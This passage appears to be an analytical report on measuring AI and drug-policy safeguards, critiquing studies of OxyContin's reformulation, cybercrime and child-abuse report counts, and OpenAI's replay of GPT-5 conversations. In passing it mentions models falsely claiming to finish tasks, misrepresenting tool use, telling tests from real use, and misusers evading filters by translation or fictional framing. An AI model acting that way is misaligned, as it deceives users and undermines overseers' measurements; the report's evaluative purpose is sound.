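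The estimate assumes that outcomes would have changed similarly in high- and low-exposure states if Purdue had kept the old tablet. This is quite believable for heroin deaths, whose levels and trends were nearly identical in the two groups of states before 2010 and diverged in 2011. The rise was also associated with earlier misuse of OxyContin in particular, not of painkillers in general, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern. Leaving out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, barely changed the estimate.

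The assumption is weaker for deaths from other opioids. These were already growing faster in high-exposure states, so the estimates depend on a guess about how long that would have continued. The estimated effects on these deaths and on overdose deaths from all drugs together are not statistically significant. The estimates for all drugs are positive, meaning more deaths, so they provide no evidence that the new tablet saved lives, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

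The exposure measure comes from a survey, and random error in it pulls d towards zero. The measure may also capture temporary peaks in some states, which would introduce regression to the mean. The estimate is 1.3 extra heroin deaths using only the 2008–09 survey and 2.7 using only the 2004–05 survey.

The estimate for misuse also depends on the baseline. The extra fall is 0.8 percentage points relative to 2008–09 but only 0.4 relative to the earlier surveys. Alpert and colleagues divide 2.5 by 0.8 and conclude that each percentage point of misuse removed by the new tablet led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000. If misuse was temporarily high in 2008–09 and 0.4 is the better figure, the result is about 6 more deaths per 100,000.

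### Effects common to every state

The year constants g_t keep national trends from biasing the estimate, but they also absorb any effect of the safeguard that is the same everywhere. Suppose the new tablet discouraged some people from ever starting on opioids, preventing one overdose death per 100,000 in every state. That reduction would be absorbed into g_t and leave d unchanged. So the model can estimate how much more the reformulation affected some states than others, but not its total national effect.

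To estimate the national effect, Alpert and colleagues further assume that, without the reformulation, heroin deaths across the country would have risen as they would in a hypothetical state with no earlier OxyContin misuse. They predict that the death rate in such a state would have risen by 21 percent between 2010 and 2013. The actual national rate rose by 101 percent, so they conclude that the reformulation may explain as much as 80 percent of the rise.

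No state was free of OxyContin misuse, as they acknowledge, so the 80 percent estimate extrapolates beyond the data. It also requires that the reformulation had no effect where nobody had misused OxyContin. If new demand encouraged heroin dealers to expand into every state, the reformulation affected even the least exposed states, and 80 percent is too low. It could be too high if heroin deaths did not rise linearly with exposure.

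### Searching for the date of the change

Evans and colleagues first looked for breaks in the national series without assuming that anything happened in August 2010. They treated each month from 2009 to 2011 in turn as a possible break, fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, and tested whether the two differed. The most likely break, the month with the largest test statistic, was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked had a significant downward break in the third quarter of 2010.

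This method is useful when outsiders don't know exactly when a safeguard went live, as with Grok's filters. The estimated break matches the date of Purdue's switch, which is strong evidence of a connection because the calculation did not use that date. But the match can't rule out the effect of another event in the same weeks. The main alternative explanation is Florida's crackdown on clinics, but most of it took effect in the second half of 2011. In states whose residents probably did not use those clinics, the most likely date of the break was still August 2010.

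Evans and colleagues looked for a break in the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids and found none that was statistically significant. This is consistent with their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new tablet prevented, but also with a modest net benefit or harm. The "prevented" deaths are those expected if deaths from other opioids had kept rising. Those deaths mostly stopped growing after 2010.

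Their comparison of four groups of states is more informative than the national result. They grouped states by the supply of oxycodone to pharmacies and other outlets and by the number of heroin deaths, which indicated how easy heroin was to find. Growth in the combined death rate did not slow where both were high. It did slow where oxycodone was common but heroin was scarce, and the difference between these two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). The safeguard may therefore have saved lives in some places and not in others, depending on what people could switch to. The benefit is less clear once the data include 2013 and 2014, when fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, was spreading.

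### Did OxyContin users start using heroin?

*The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers from individuals, because state death rates can't show whether the people who died of heroin had ever misused OxyContin. The sample was 81,400 adults who had misused a prescription painkiller before the switch. The exposed group was the about 17,000 who had misused OxyContin, and the rest had misused only other painkillers. Four of the nine authors worked for the FDA, which has encouraged companies to develop abuse-deterrent tablets.

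| In the past year | Exposed, 2005–2010 | Exposed, 2011–2014 | Others, 2005–2010 | Others, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused a prescription painkiller | 55.8% | 41.9% | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Used heroin | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Used heroin for the first time | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, Wolff and colleagues estimate that the reformulation reduced the exposed group's odds of misusing painkillers by 21 percent and their odds of starting heroin by 58 percent. They find no effect on heroin use in general. They conclude that people switching from OxyContin probably did not cause the rise in heroin deaths.

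Their conclusion depends heavily on measuring changes as ratios. Heroin use rose by 1.8 percentage points in the exposed group and 0.2 points in the other, so difference-in-differences in percentage points would show an increase of 1.6 points due to the reformulation. In relative terms, heroin use rose by about a third in the exposed group and about 40 percent in the other, so the estimated increase disappears. Which calculation is right depends on whether, without the reformulation, heroin use would have grown by the same proportion in both groups or by the same number of percentage points. The survey data aren't enough to tell which. Alpert and colleagues largely avoid the problem because their high- and low-exposure states started with similar rates of heroin deaths.

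The 58 percent figure is fragile for the same reason. First-time heroin use stayed at 1.7 percent in the exposed group, and the apparent benefit comes from a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the comparison group.

Still, if very large numbers of OxyContin users had moved to heroin, first-time heroin use in the exposed group should have risen. The survey excludes people who are homeless or in institutions, so it may have missed a rise among them. Deaths could also have risen without many new users, if people who already took both drugs replaced OxyContin with more heroin. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey in which a third of OxyContin users said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of that third named heroin.

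### Another painkiller that people could still crush

Graham and colleagues argue that earlier studies overlooked a legal substitute, Opana ER. It was a slow-release tablet of oxymorphone, an opioid about twice as strong as oxycodone, and people could crush it as they had crushed the old OxyContin. Its manufacturer, Endo, did not introduce a crush-resistant version until February 2012.

Shipment records by brand show that Opana ER use roughly doubled in the 18 months after Purdue reformulated OxyContin. Nationally, the increase offset about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin use. In Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan it offset almost all of the fall, but in Maine and Hawaii only about 3 percent. When Endo reformulated its own tablet, Opana ER use dropped back, and heroin deaths then rose faster in the states that had used the most Opana ER. Some people may therefore have moved from OxyContin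 to Opana ER and then to heroin, and a study that attributes the whole rise in heroin deaths to Purdue's reformulation would leave out the effect of Endo's.

The new Opana ER tablet may have been more dangerous than the old one. It was hard to crush, but people could still dissolve it, and some switched from snorting to injecting. Graham and colleagues cite reports that the switch contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana in 2015.

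Graham and colleagues also simulate what would have happened if Opana ER use had stayed at its earlier level. In the simulation, heroin deaths grow by 231 percent between 2009 and 2016 instead of 343 percent, and deaths from prescription opioids grow by 3 percent instead of 41 percent. The second result would mean that one product with a small share of the market accounted for nearly all the growth in prescription opioid deaths, which seems too large an effect. Opana ER use after 2010 was partly a result of the reformulation, and it may also reflect other features of the states where it was popular, such as how freely doctors there prescribed opioids.

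A more basic criticism applies to all the comparisons between states. In 2010, misuse of OxyContin was still growing in most of the country, at rates that varied from place to place. If the old tablet had stayed on the market, a state with 0.5 percent misuse might have reached 0.8 percent a few years later, and some of the additional users might have died or moved on to heroin. Graham and colleagues therefore think that their own models and those of Alpert and colleagues provide little information about what would have happened without the reformulation. The models are better suited to estimating what would have happened if Purdue had acted earlier or later, when fewer or more people were misusing the drug.

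### The longer run

The new tablet could still help over time if fewer people start misusing opioids. In a rough calculation, Evans and colleagues put this benefit at about 120 fewer deaths a year from heroin and other opioids.

Later data suggest the opposite. Graham and colleagues replicated Powell and Pacula's 2021 work and found that, from about 2014, deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl and opioid deaths overall rose more in states that had used more OxyContin before the reformulation. One explanation is that the reformulation enlarged the heroin market, and dealers then brought fentanyl into it.

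The causal claim gets weaker with each year. Fentanyl may not have reached all states at the same time, and heroin markets in the east had long differed from those in the west. If fentanyl arrived first where OxyContin had been popular, the model would attribute deaths to the reformulation that would have happened anyway. The flat trends before 2010 don't rule this out, because fentanyl was not yet a major factor then.

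### Exposure measures for an AI safeguard

An AI developer could use the same equation with countries, languages or types of request in place of states. Y_st would be the rate of harmful outputs in a random sample labelled by reviewers, and Exposure_s would be the rate of misuse some months before the safeguard launched.

Grouping users by country gives the most groups, but a local fad just before launch can distort the exposure measure, so the developer should average it over a longer period. New laws and school holidays also affect countries differently, and some misusers hide their location.

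In a comparison across languages, high exposure may not mean that the safeguard had much effect. A filter that works well in English may miss most harmful requests in Thai, even if misuse in Thai was common. Misusers can also translate a blocked request into a language that the filter handles badly. The estimate would then count the same displacement twice, as a fall in misuse in the first language and a rise in the second.

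Types of request differ the most in their exposure to the safeguard, since a filter on sexual images should hardly affect requests for computer code. But they are also the least likely to have followed the same trend without the safeguard. For example, a better image model may double the demand for edited photographs and leave coding requests unchanged. People can also shift a request from one type to another by presenting it as fiction or medical research.

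Moderation records are a poor source for the exposure measure in any of these groupings, because they also reflect how closely moderators were looking. The developer can get a better measure by running a random sample of old requests through the new filter and calculating the share of each group's harmful requests it would have blocked. Multiplying that share by the group's earlier rate of harmful requests gives an estimate of how much misuse the filter could have stopped in that group. Alpert and colleagues could not test the new tablet on past behaviour in this way.

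Researchers could detect a rise in heroin deaths after OxyContin's reformulation because death certificates can list any drug, whoever sold it. An AI developer's own logs would show only that the misuse had stopped on its service, not whether it had moved elsewhere.

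## Abuse reports after the release of ChatGPT and later models

Researchers have also used these methods to argue that the release of a model caused a rise in abuse. The counterfactual is the number of reports there would have been without the model, and the identification assumptions are the same as for a safeguard. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. A 2025 study uses that date as the interruption in two time series of reported cybercrime. It finds a sudden rise in both and presents this as support for the view that generative AI amplifies crime.

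### Two jumps at the end of 2022

The first series comes from AbuseIPDB, a site where system administrators report internet (IP) addresses that attack or spam them. It contains 464,190,074 reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. The second comes from Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency fraud, and has 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023. The researchers fitted the weekly counts with the standard interrupted time series (ITS) model, which allows for a jump and a change of slope.

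| Change in the weekly count | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the release, per week | +14,110 (−454 to +28,700) | +4.2 (+1.3 to +7.2) |
| Jump at the release | +1,120,000 (+625,000 to +1,610,000) | +722 (+416 to +1,028) |
| Change in slope afterwards, per week | −16,670 (−35,300 to +1,960) | +10.2 (+0.3 to +20.1) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The jump is about 24 percent for AbuseIPDB and 76 percent for Chainabuse, relative to the level the old trend predicts for the week of the release.

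The estimated effect in the AbuseIPDB series starts at 1.12 million a week and then shrinks by 16,670 every week. The study calls this decline trivial because 16,670 is tiny next to 1.12 million, but over 47 weeks it adds up to about 783,000, which leaves an effect of only 337,000 a week at the end of the data. If the estimate is right, 70 percent of the effect had gone within a year, while more and more people were using generative AI. The study suggests that potential victims became more alert and that defences improved, but a temporary wave of attacks unrelated to AI would produce the same pattern.

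The margins of error in the table are also too narrow, because the main model ignores the correlation between neighbouring weeks (about 0.6 in both series). The researchers therefore ran a second model that allows for this correlation and, for Chainabuse, also controls for the price of Bitcoin. In the second model for Chainabuse, the jump in scam reports is 700, with an interval from 58 to 1,342, and the change in slope is no longer significant. For AbuseIPDB, the second model's coefficients are identical to the first model's in every published digit. Allowing for the correlation normally shifts the estimates at least slightly, so the software may have stopped at its starting values.

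The Chainabuse regression also doesn't match the stated number of reports. In a least-squares regression with a constant term, the fitted values always add up to the total of the data. The weekly fitted values for Chainabuse add up to about 163,000, but the stated total is 281,115. For AbuseIPDB, they add up to about 470 million, close to the stated total. The Chainabuse regression may have used only some of the reports, and the estimate could change if the rest were included.

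### Other explanations for the jumps

The researchers advise caution about causality because observational data often omit factors that could have influenced the outcome. For cryptocurrency scams, one obvious factor is the collapse of the exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its customers lost access to their money, which gave fraudsters a large group of desperate people to target and gave everyone who held cryptocurrency a reason to look for somewhere to report fraud. Controlling for the Bitcoin price does not remove this effect, because the customers were locked out regardless of the price.

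Chainabuse was also very new. The blockchain analytics company TRM Labs launched it in May 2022, only about seven months before ChatGPT, so the first 16 months of the series predate the site and must consist of reports that someone imported or filed late. A new reporting site normally receives more reports as more people hear of it. A straight line fitted mostly to data from before the site existed can't show how fast it would have grown without ChatGPT.

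AbuseIPDB was well established by 2022, but organizations can connect their security systems to it to report addresses automatically. A few large new participants could add hundreds of thousands of addresses a week even if the number of attacks stayed the same. The site publishes only the last 30 days of data, so the researchers had to reconstruct the series from copies in the Internet Archive, and gaps between copies could distort it further.

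Gradual adoption wouldn't produce a sharp jump either. Criminals had to try the chatbot, find a use for it and carry out attacks, and their victims had to notice and report them. This suggests that reports would rise at an increasing rate over some months. The regression can't rule out that pattern, because it estimates the jump from all the weeks on both sides of 30 November, and a step in October or January would also produce a large coefficient for that date. Testing every possible date for a break, as Evans and colleagues did for OxyContin, would show whether the data favour the release date. Even then, a noisy weekly series might not separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of FTX's collapse.

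Neither count records whether anyone used AI, which is the most serious gap. An AbuseIPDB report identifies the address an attack came from, but not who wrote the attacker's code. Much of the activity that administrators report there, such as scanning for open ports, was fully automated long before 2022, so it could serve as a placebo outcome. If port scans rose by a quarter along with everything else, ChatGPT would be an unlikely cause of the increase.

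Posts on cybercrime forums suggest a much smaller early effect. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses posts from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection, to examine whether people on these forums took up AI tools. According to the University of Edinburgh, the study found limited uptake, with some use in advanced automation, especially social engineering and bot farming. Most cybercrime already relied on ready-made tools that required little skill, so chatbots added less.

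If adoption was still limited more than three years after ChatGPT's release, the first version is unlikely to have raised malicious activity by a quarter almost at once. The forums are an incomplete record, since skilled groups may not discuss their methods there. The study also attributes a significant reduction in harm to the guardrails on major chatbots, but notes early signs that forum users were getting around them. Posts about refused requests could support a claim about the direct effect, but estimating the net effect would require knowing what people did after the refusal.

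### The attacks of autumn 2026

The forum study came out in March 2026, before the latest rise in attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The October figure is about 52 reports a day, roughly eight times the spring rate.

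The case for AI as a cause is stronger here than in 2022, because the NCSC described how the attackers worked. They combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The evidence from Japan is weaker, because AI is only a suspected factor in many of the breaches there.

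No official appears to have tied the rise to the release of a particular model, or to a failed or missing safeguard. Timing alone couldn't establish such a link, because developers release models so often that almost any month in 2026 would contain a candidate, and an ITS model needs a more precise date than "since September". Model names in files seized from attackers would be stronger evidence, as would matches between known attacks and developers' internal logs. The logs could help with attacks made through resold accounts, but not with those that use open models on the attackers' own machines.

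Misusers driven from the main commercial services by safeguards would likely turn to the two routes the NCSC named, so the rise could include displacement. But attackers may have chosen open models simply because they are cheap, and attack counts don't show which motive they had.

The Japanese figure is a count of reports, and one break-in at a software supplier can lead dozens of its clients to file separate ones. Publicity about AI attacks may also prompt companies to check systems they would otherwise have ignored. An eightfold rise within months is too large to attribute to greater vigilance alone, but a few incidents at shared suppliers could account for much of it. The regulator could check this by counting each original break-in once and dating it by when the attackers got in.

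### How Amazon came to dominate the child-abuse figures

One company's reporting can almost entirely determine the yearly count of AI-related reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects tips about child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a count of 4,700 for 2023. The count rose to 67,000 in 2024 and, with Amazon's reports included, to 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC released the 2025 total at the end of March 2026, so the 2026 total probably won't appear before spring 2027.

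Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 files it had flagged in 2025 while scanning public web data for AI training. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, and the other 99.6 percent were false positives. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Star, that Amazon had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything. Almost none of the reports were therefore evidence of abuse images, whether AI-generated or not.

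The confusion came from the reporting form's single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for different things, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. A company may tick it for a new AI-generated image, a written request for one, an old photograph that a user uploaded to a chatbot, or a match in training data. NCMEC's later breakdown separates some of these cases.

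| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,098,047 |
| Abuse material in other training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file, no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | more than 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
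| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | more than 133,000 |

About 182,000 reports, an eighth of the total, concern users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. The categories add up to around 1.43 million, which leaves about 70,000 reports unaccounted for. Most of these may also belong in the unclear group, which EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts at more than 200,000.

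The sixfold rise that remains after subtracting Amazon's 2025 reports probably understates the growth in other companies' reports, because Amazon AI Services also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If that year's AI total included all of them, the other companies' reports rose elevenfold, from about 36,000 to 400,000. Neither figure measures how fast misuse grew, since AI companies were adding detection systems in the same period.

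Even without Amazon, a few companies account for most of the reports. OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Together with Amazon's 380,000, that was about 94 percent of the 485,000 AI-related reports first announced for those months. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) later gave the total as 440,419, without explaining the difference. OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, and follow-up reports count separately, so its number isn't a count of offenders either.

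The series will probably break again in 2026. Amazon has retracted 1,093,671 of its reports and says it has since improved its detection and substantially cut false positives. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also notes better reports in early 2026 from Amazon, the dating app Grindr and xAI. If Amazon's reports fall to a few thousand, the national total could drop by more than 40 percent even if every other company doubled its reports.

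A count that does not depend on Amazon rose instead. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British hotline, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. This count has the advantage of including only images that the hotline identified as AI-generated, but it depends on where the hotline's analysts look and what the public sends them.

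Counting files that trained staff have labelled also works better for NCMEC's data. From 2023 to 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000. An analyst who relied on the companies' labels would have missed at least nine in ten of the files that NCMEC recognized.

### What a new reporting duty does to a series

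Laws, like companies, can abruptly change how much abuse is reported. In 2024 the US Congress passed the REPORT Act, which requires online services to report child sex trafficking and online enticement (contacting a child to commit a sexual offence). Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, trafficking reports to NCMEC rose from 5,976 to 62,891, and enticement reports rose from 292,951 to 518,720. NCMEC attributes the spike in trafficking reports to the Act.

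Trafficking reports rose about fourfold from 2024 to 2025, but more than tenfold from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2025. One would expect the full-year increase to be smaller if companies had already started to comply in the second half of 2024, raising that year's total. Annual totals alone would make what was mainly a single abrupt increase look like two years of growth.

The same duty increased reports tenfold in one category and by 77 percent in the other, so it would be a mistake to use one as the comparison series for a safeguard aimed at the other.

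The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Both laws concern severe events, so they should hardly affect counts of spam or sexual deepfakes. They matter most for counts of the rare harms that are already the hardest to analyse.

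Suppose 100 serious incidents happen each month and developers disclose 10 percent of them. A new reporting duty raises that share to 60 percent in the same month that a safeguard halves the number of incidents. Disclosed incidents rise from 10 to 30 (0.6 × 50), and the safeguard appears to have tripled the harm. The bias can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If a safeguard launches six months after the duty began, when developers have just finished reporting a backlog of old cases, the count falls even if the safeguard has no effect.

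Reporting may not change on the date the law takes effect. Some companies prepare early, others wait for guidance or for the first fine, and the share of incidents reported can keep rising for a year, so a single jump in the regression doesn't capture the change. It would be better to follow only companies that already reported consistently before the law required it, and to date each incident by when it happened. Companies that reported voluntarily are probably not typical, but changes in their incident counts are less likely to result from changes in reporting.

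Penalties can also distort report counts. The REPORT Act raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly fail to report, but they face no comparable penalty for filing doubtful reports. This gives them a reason to over-report, so an evaluator should ask for the number of confirmed cases as well as the number of reports.

### Incident databases and the news

Public databases of AI incidents are independent of any one company but rely on journalists to report the incidents. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 AI-assisted frauds a month, and in the excitement after a famous model's release the press covers 2 percent of them. The database gains 20 entries a month. A year later, interest has faded and the press covers 0.5 percent. Even if the number of frauds has doubled, the database gains only 10 entries a month. Developers often ship safeguards in response to bad press, so coverage is likely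 to decline after a safeguard launches, making it look as if the safeguard reduced misuse.

The databases are also more likely to include harms in which the AI is visible. A deepfake video of a politician is recognizably AI-made, while a well-written phishing email could come from a chatbot or a fluent human. A rise in recorded AI fraud after a release may mean only that police and victims have started to ask about AI. Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. A database that groups all coverage of an event together would list Grok's millions of sexualized edits in January 2026 as one entry.

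Volunteers and editors often add an incident to the database months after it happened, so the latest months in any download are incomplete. If half of all entries arrive within three months and the rest within a year, a safeguard launched three months ago will seem to have prevented a large share of incidents even if it had no effect. The analyst can correct for this by comparing monthly counts taken after the same delay, such as three months after each month ended. This requires dated copies of the database, which an outsider can start saving well before a developer announces a safeguard.

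## OpenAI's measurements across four GPT-5 releases

A developer can grade a random sample of its own conversations instead of relying on reports or press coverage. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to measure how often four successive OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) produced 20 kinds of unwanted output, such as sexual content, help with violent crime and invented facts. For the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments, but the largest changes came between deployments.

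This makes small effects hard to detect in an ITS analysis. If a rate often moves by half while the model stays the same, you can't tell from the series alone whether a new model lowered it by a fifth. The study lists 27 changes in disallowed content from one model to the next, and 14 of them were smaller than 1.5-fold.

Large effects are easier to detect, especially when they reverse. Hateful output rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. A slow drift in what users ask for would be unlikely to change direction at each release.

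Some of the variation within a deployment is probably due to chance. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week if they were evenly spread. A category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would then average less than one case a week. OpenAI could reduce this noise by grading more conversations.

System-prompt updates are harder to deal with. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Williams and colleagues warn that updates to it, along with other adjustments during deployment, confound their comparison. Part of the variation under one model may therefore come from OpenAI's own changes. Without those changes, the series might vary less and an ITS could detect smaller effects. The changes also mean that the weeks before a release are not an untreated baseline, and that a placebo date in the middle of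 a deployment may coincide with a real intervention.

### Replaying old requests through a new model

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict each model's rates from conversations with an earlier model. They drew a random sample of these conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then labelled the reply.

Let r(X→Y) be the rate of unwanted output when model X answers requests made to model Y. When X replaces Y, the rate changes from r(Y→Y) to r(X→X). Adding and subtracting r(X→Y) splits this change in two:

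r(X→X) − r(Y→Y) = [r(X→Y) − r(Y→Y)] + [r(X→X) − r(X→Y)]

Only the model changes in the first bracket (the model part), and only the requests change in the second (the request part).

Suppose the old model produces 40 harmful replies per 100,000, and the new model, given the same requests, produces 16. After the release, people send different requests, and the new model produces 22. The change in model contributes 16 − 40 = −24 and the change in requests contributes 22 − 16 = +6, for a total change of −18. An ITS of a series with no trend would estimate only the total.

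The model part is a direct effect. Replay measures it on real requests in their usual proportions, and models rarely classify these as tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones and almost all conventional test cases. The model part includes the effect of every difference between the two models, so to measure the effect of one filter, a developer would have to replay the requests through the same model with and without that filter.

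The request part includes attacker adaptation and every other change in use, such as students coming back from holiday, a news story prompting a wave of questions, or a better model attracting people with different needs. In the example, the +6 could mean that misusers found new wording and undid a quarter of the improvement, or that more people asked for violent fiction.

The requests also depend partly on the model. A conversation cut off at the fifth message contains the old model's earlier replies. If the old model had already started to help with something harmful, the new model has to continue from there, even though it might have ended the exchange by refusing at the first message. The request part therefore includes some of the benefit of such early refusals.

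The split also depends on the order of the steps. A developer could instead replay the new requests through the old model. Suppose that gives r(Y→X) = 70, because the new wording works better on the old model. The change in requests then accounts for 70 − 40 = +30 and the change of model for 22 − 70 = −48, so the total is still −18. Both splits are valid, but the first measures the new model's effect on the requests people used to make, and the second measures its effect on the requests they make now. Reporting both would show whether the safeguard's direct effect depends on how people have adapted.

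A placebo test could indicate how much of the request part is ordinary drift. The developer would replay requests from successive weeks before the launch through one model with one system prompt. Because only the requests would vary, any change in the rate beyond chance would come from them. If the rate regularly moved by 6 per 100,000 from month to month, a request part of +6 after the launch would not be evidence of adaptation. This series would also remove confounding by system-prompt updates.

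For the switch from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the request part was moderate. GPT-5.4's rates on the two sets of requests differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. But this was a general upgrade, so misusers had less reason to change their behaviour than they would after a crackdown on something they wanted.

### How well replay predicted the real rates

Using r(X→Y) as a forecast for the new model assumes that the request part is zero. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the deployments studied.

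Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's standard test set in nine categories of disallowed content. The test set consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate later changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent) and the test set in 7 (54 percent). Three of the test set's six misses were in the extremism category, where it recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the test set 9 times, both about as good as chance.

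Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

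For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Replay's average would have been better than the assumption's without the fabricated facts category, where replay predicted 127 cases per 100,000. The old rate was 268 and the actual new rate was 322. Replay also did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer would most want to predict.

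The team registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but revised them on 20 April after improving the method, so they were not quite forecasts made in advance. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by the time of the revision. The team later corrected one of GPT-5.2's rates, which they had copied wrongly in a way that made replay look better.

Replay's least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from the replay set-up, since GPT-5.4 didn't reproduce its real rate even when it answered its own users' requests in replay. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between their software for generating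 replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

Such errors can ruin the split between the model's effect and the effect of changes in requests. GPT-5.2's real rate of calculator hacking was 11.0. Combining the real rates with the replayed 1.7 would suggest that the new model cut the behaviour by 85 percent and that changes in users' requests then raised it twentyfold, which is absurd. A developer should therefore obtain every term in the equation by replay, including r(Y→Y) and r(X→X), and use the real rates to check them.

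Replay is hardest for agents, which act on files, websites and other systems. If an unreleased model actually repeated those actions, it could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool responses. When a model was shown a real and a simulated continuation, it did no better than chance at picking the real one. The researchers tested this method on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, so it is uncertain how well it would work for an attacker's session, which depends on a victim's network that OpenAI can't copy.

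### People and harms outside the sample

The ChatGPT sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything sent through the API, the interface that lets other software use the models. Careful misusers are probably overrepresented among the people left out. If a safeguard prompted some misusers to switch off data sharing or move to the API, the measured rate would fall even though they were still misusing an OpenAI model.

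At most nine of the 20 categories involve a user who might be seeking something harmful. Another nine concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, and two cover replies that reinforce delusions or encourage emotional dependence. Even in the categories that may involve misuse, the study counts what the model wrote, not what anyone did with it. These counts also don't reflect severity, although one reply with working instructions for an attack may matter more than a thousand insults.

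The graders are models too, and their false alarms matter when rates are this low. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5 replies per 100,000 regardless of which model wrote them. If the true rate falls 80 percent, from 10 to 2 per 100,000, the measured rate falls only 53 percent, from 15 to 7. For the categories about deception, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so a new model that reasoned less openly would seem more honest.

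Rare harms remain out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Outside researchers can do a rougher version of the replay with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent data, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. Researchers could use this method to estimate the model part of a change, provided they ran the old version before the developer withdrew it. But the conversations are too old to contain wording that misusers have invented in response to recent safeguards, so the estimate could be too favourable.

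### What developers publish instead

Most of the figures that developers publish regularly are counts of enforcement actions, such as account bans. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Its series starts with 1.1 million bans in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
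|---|---|---|---|---|
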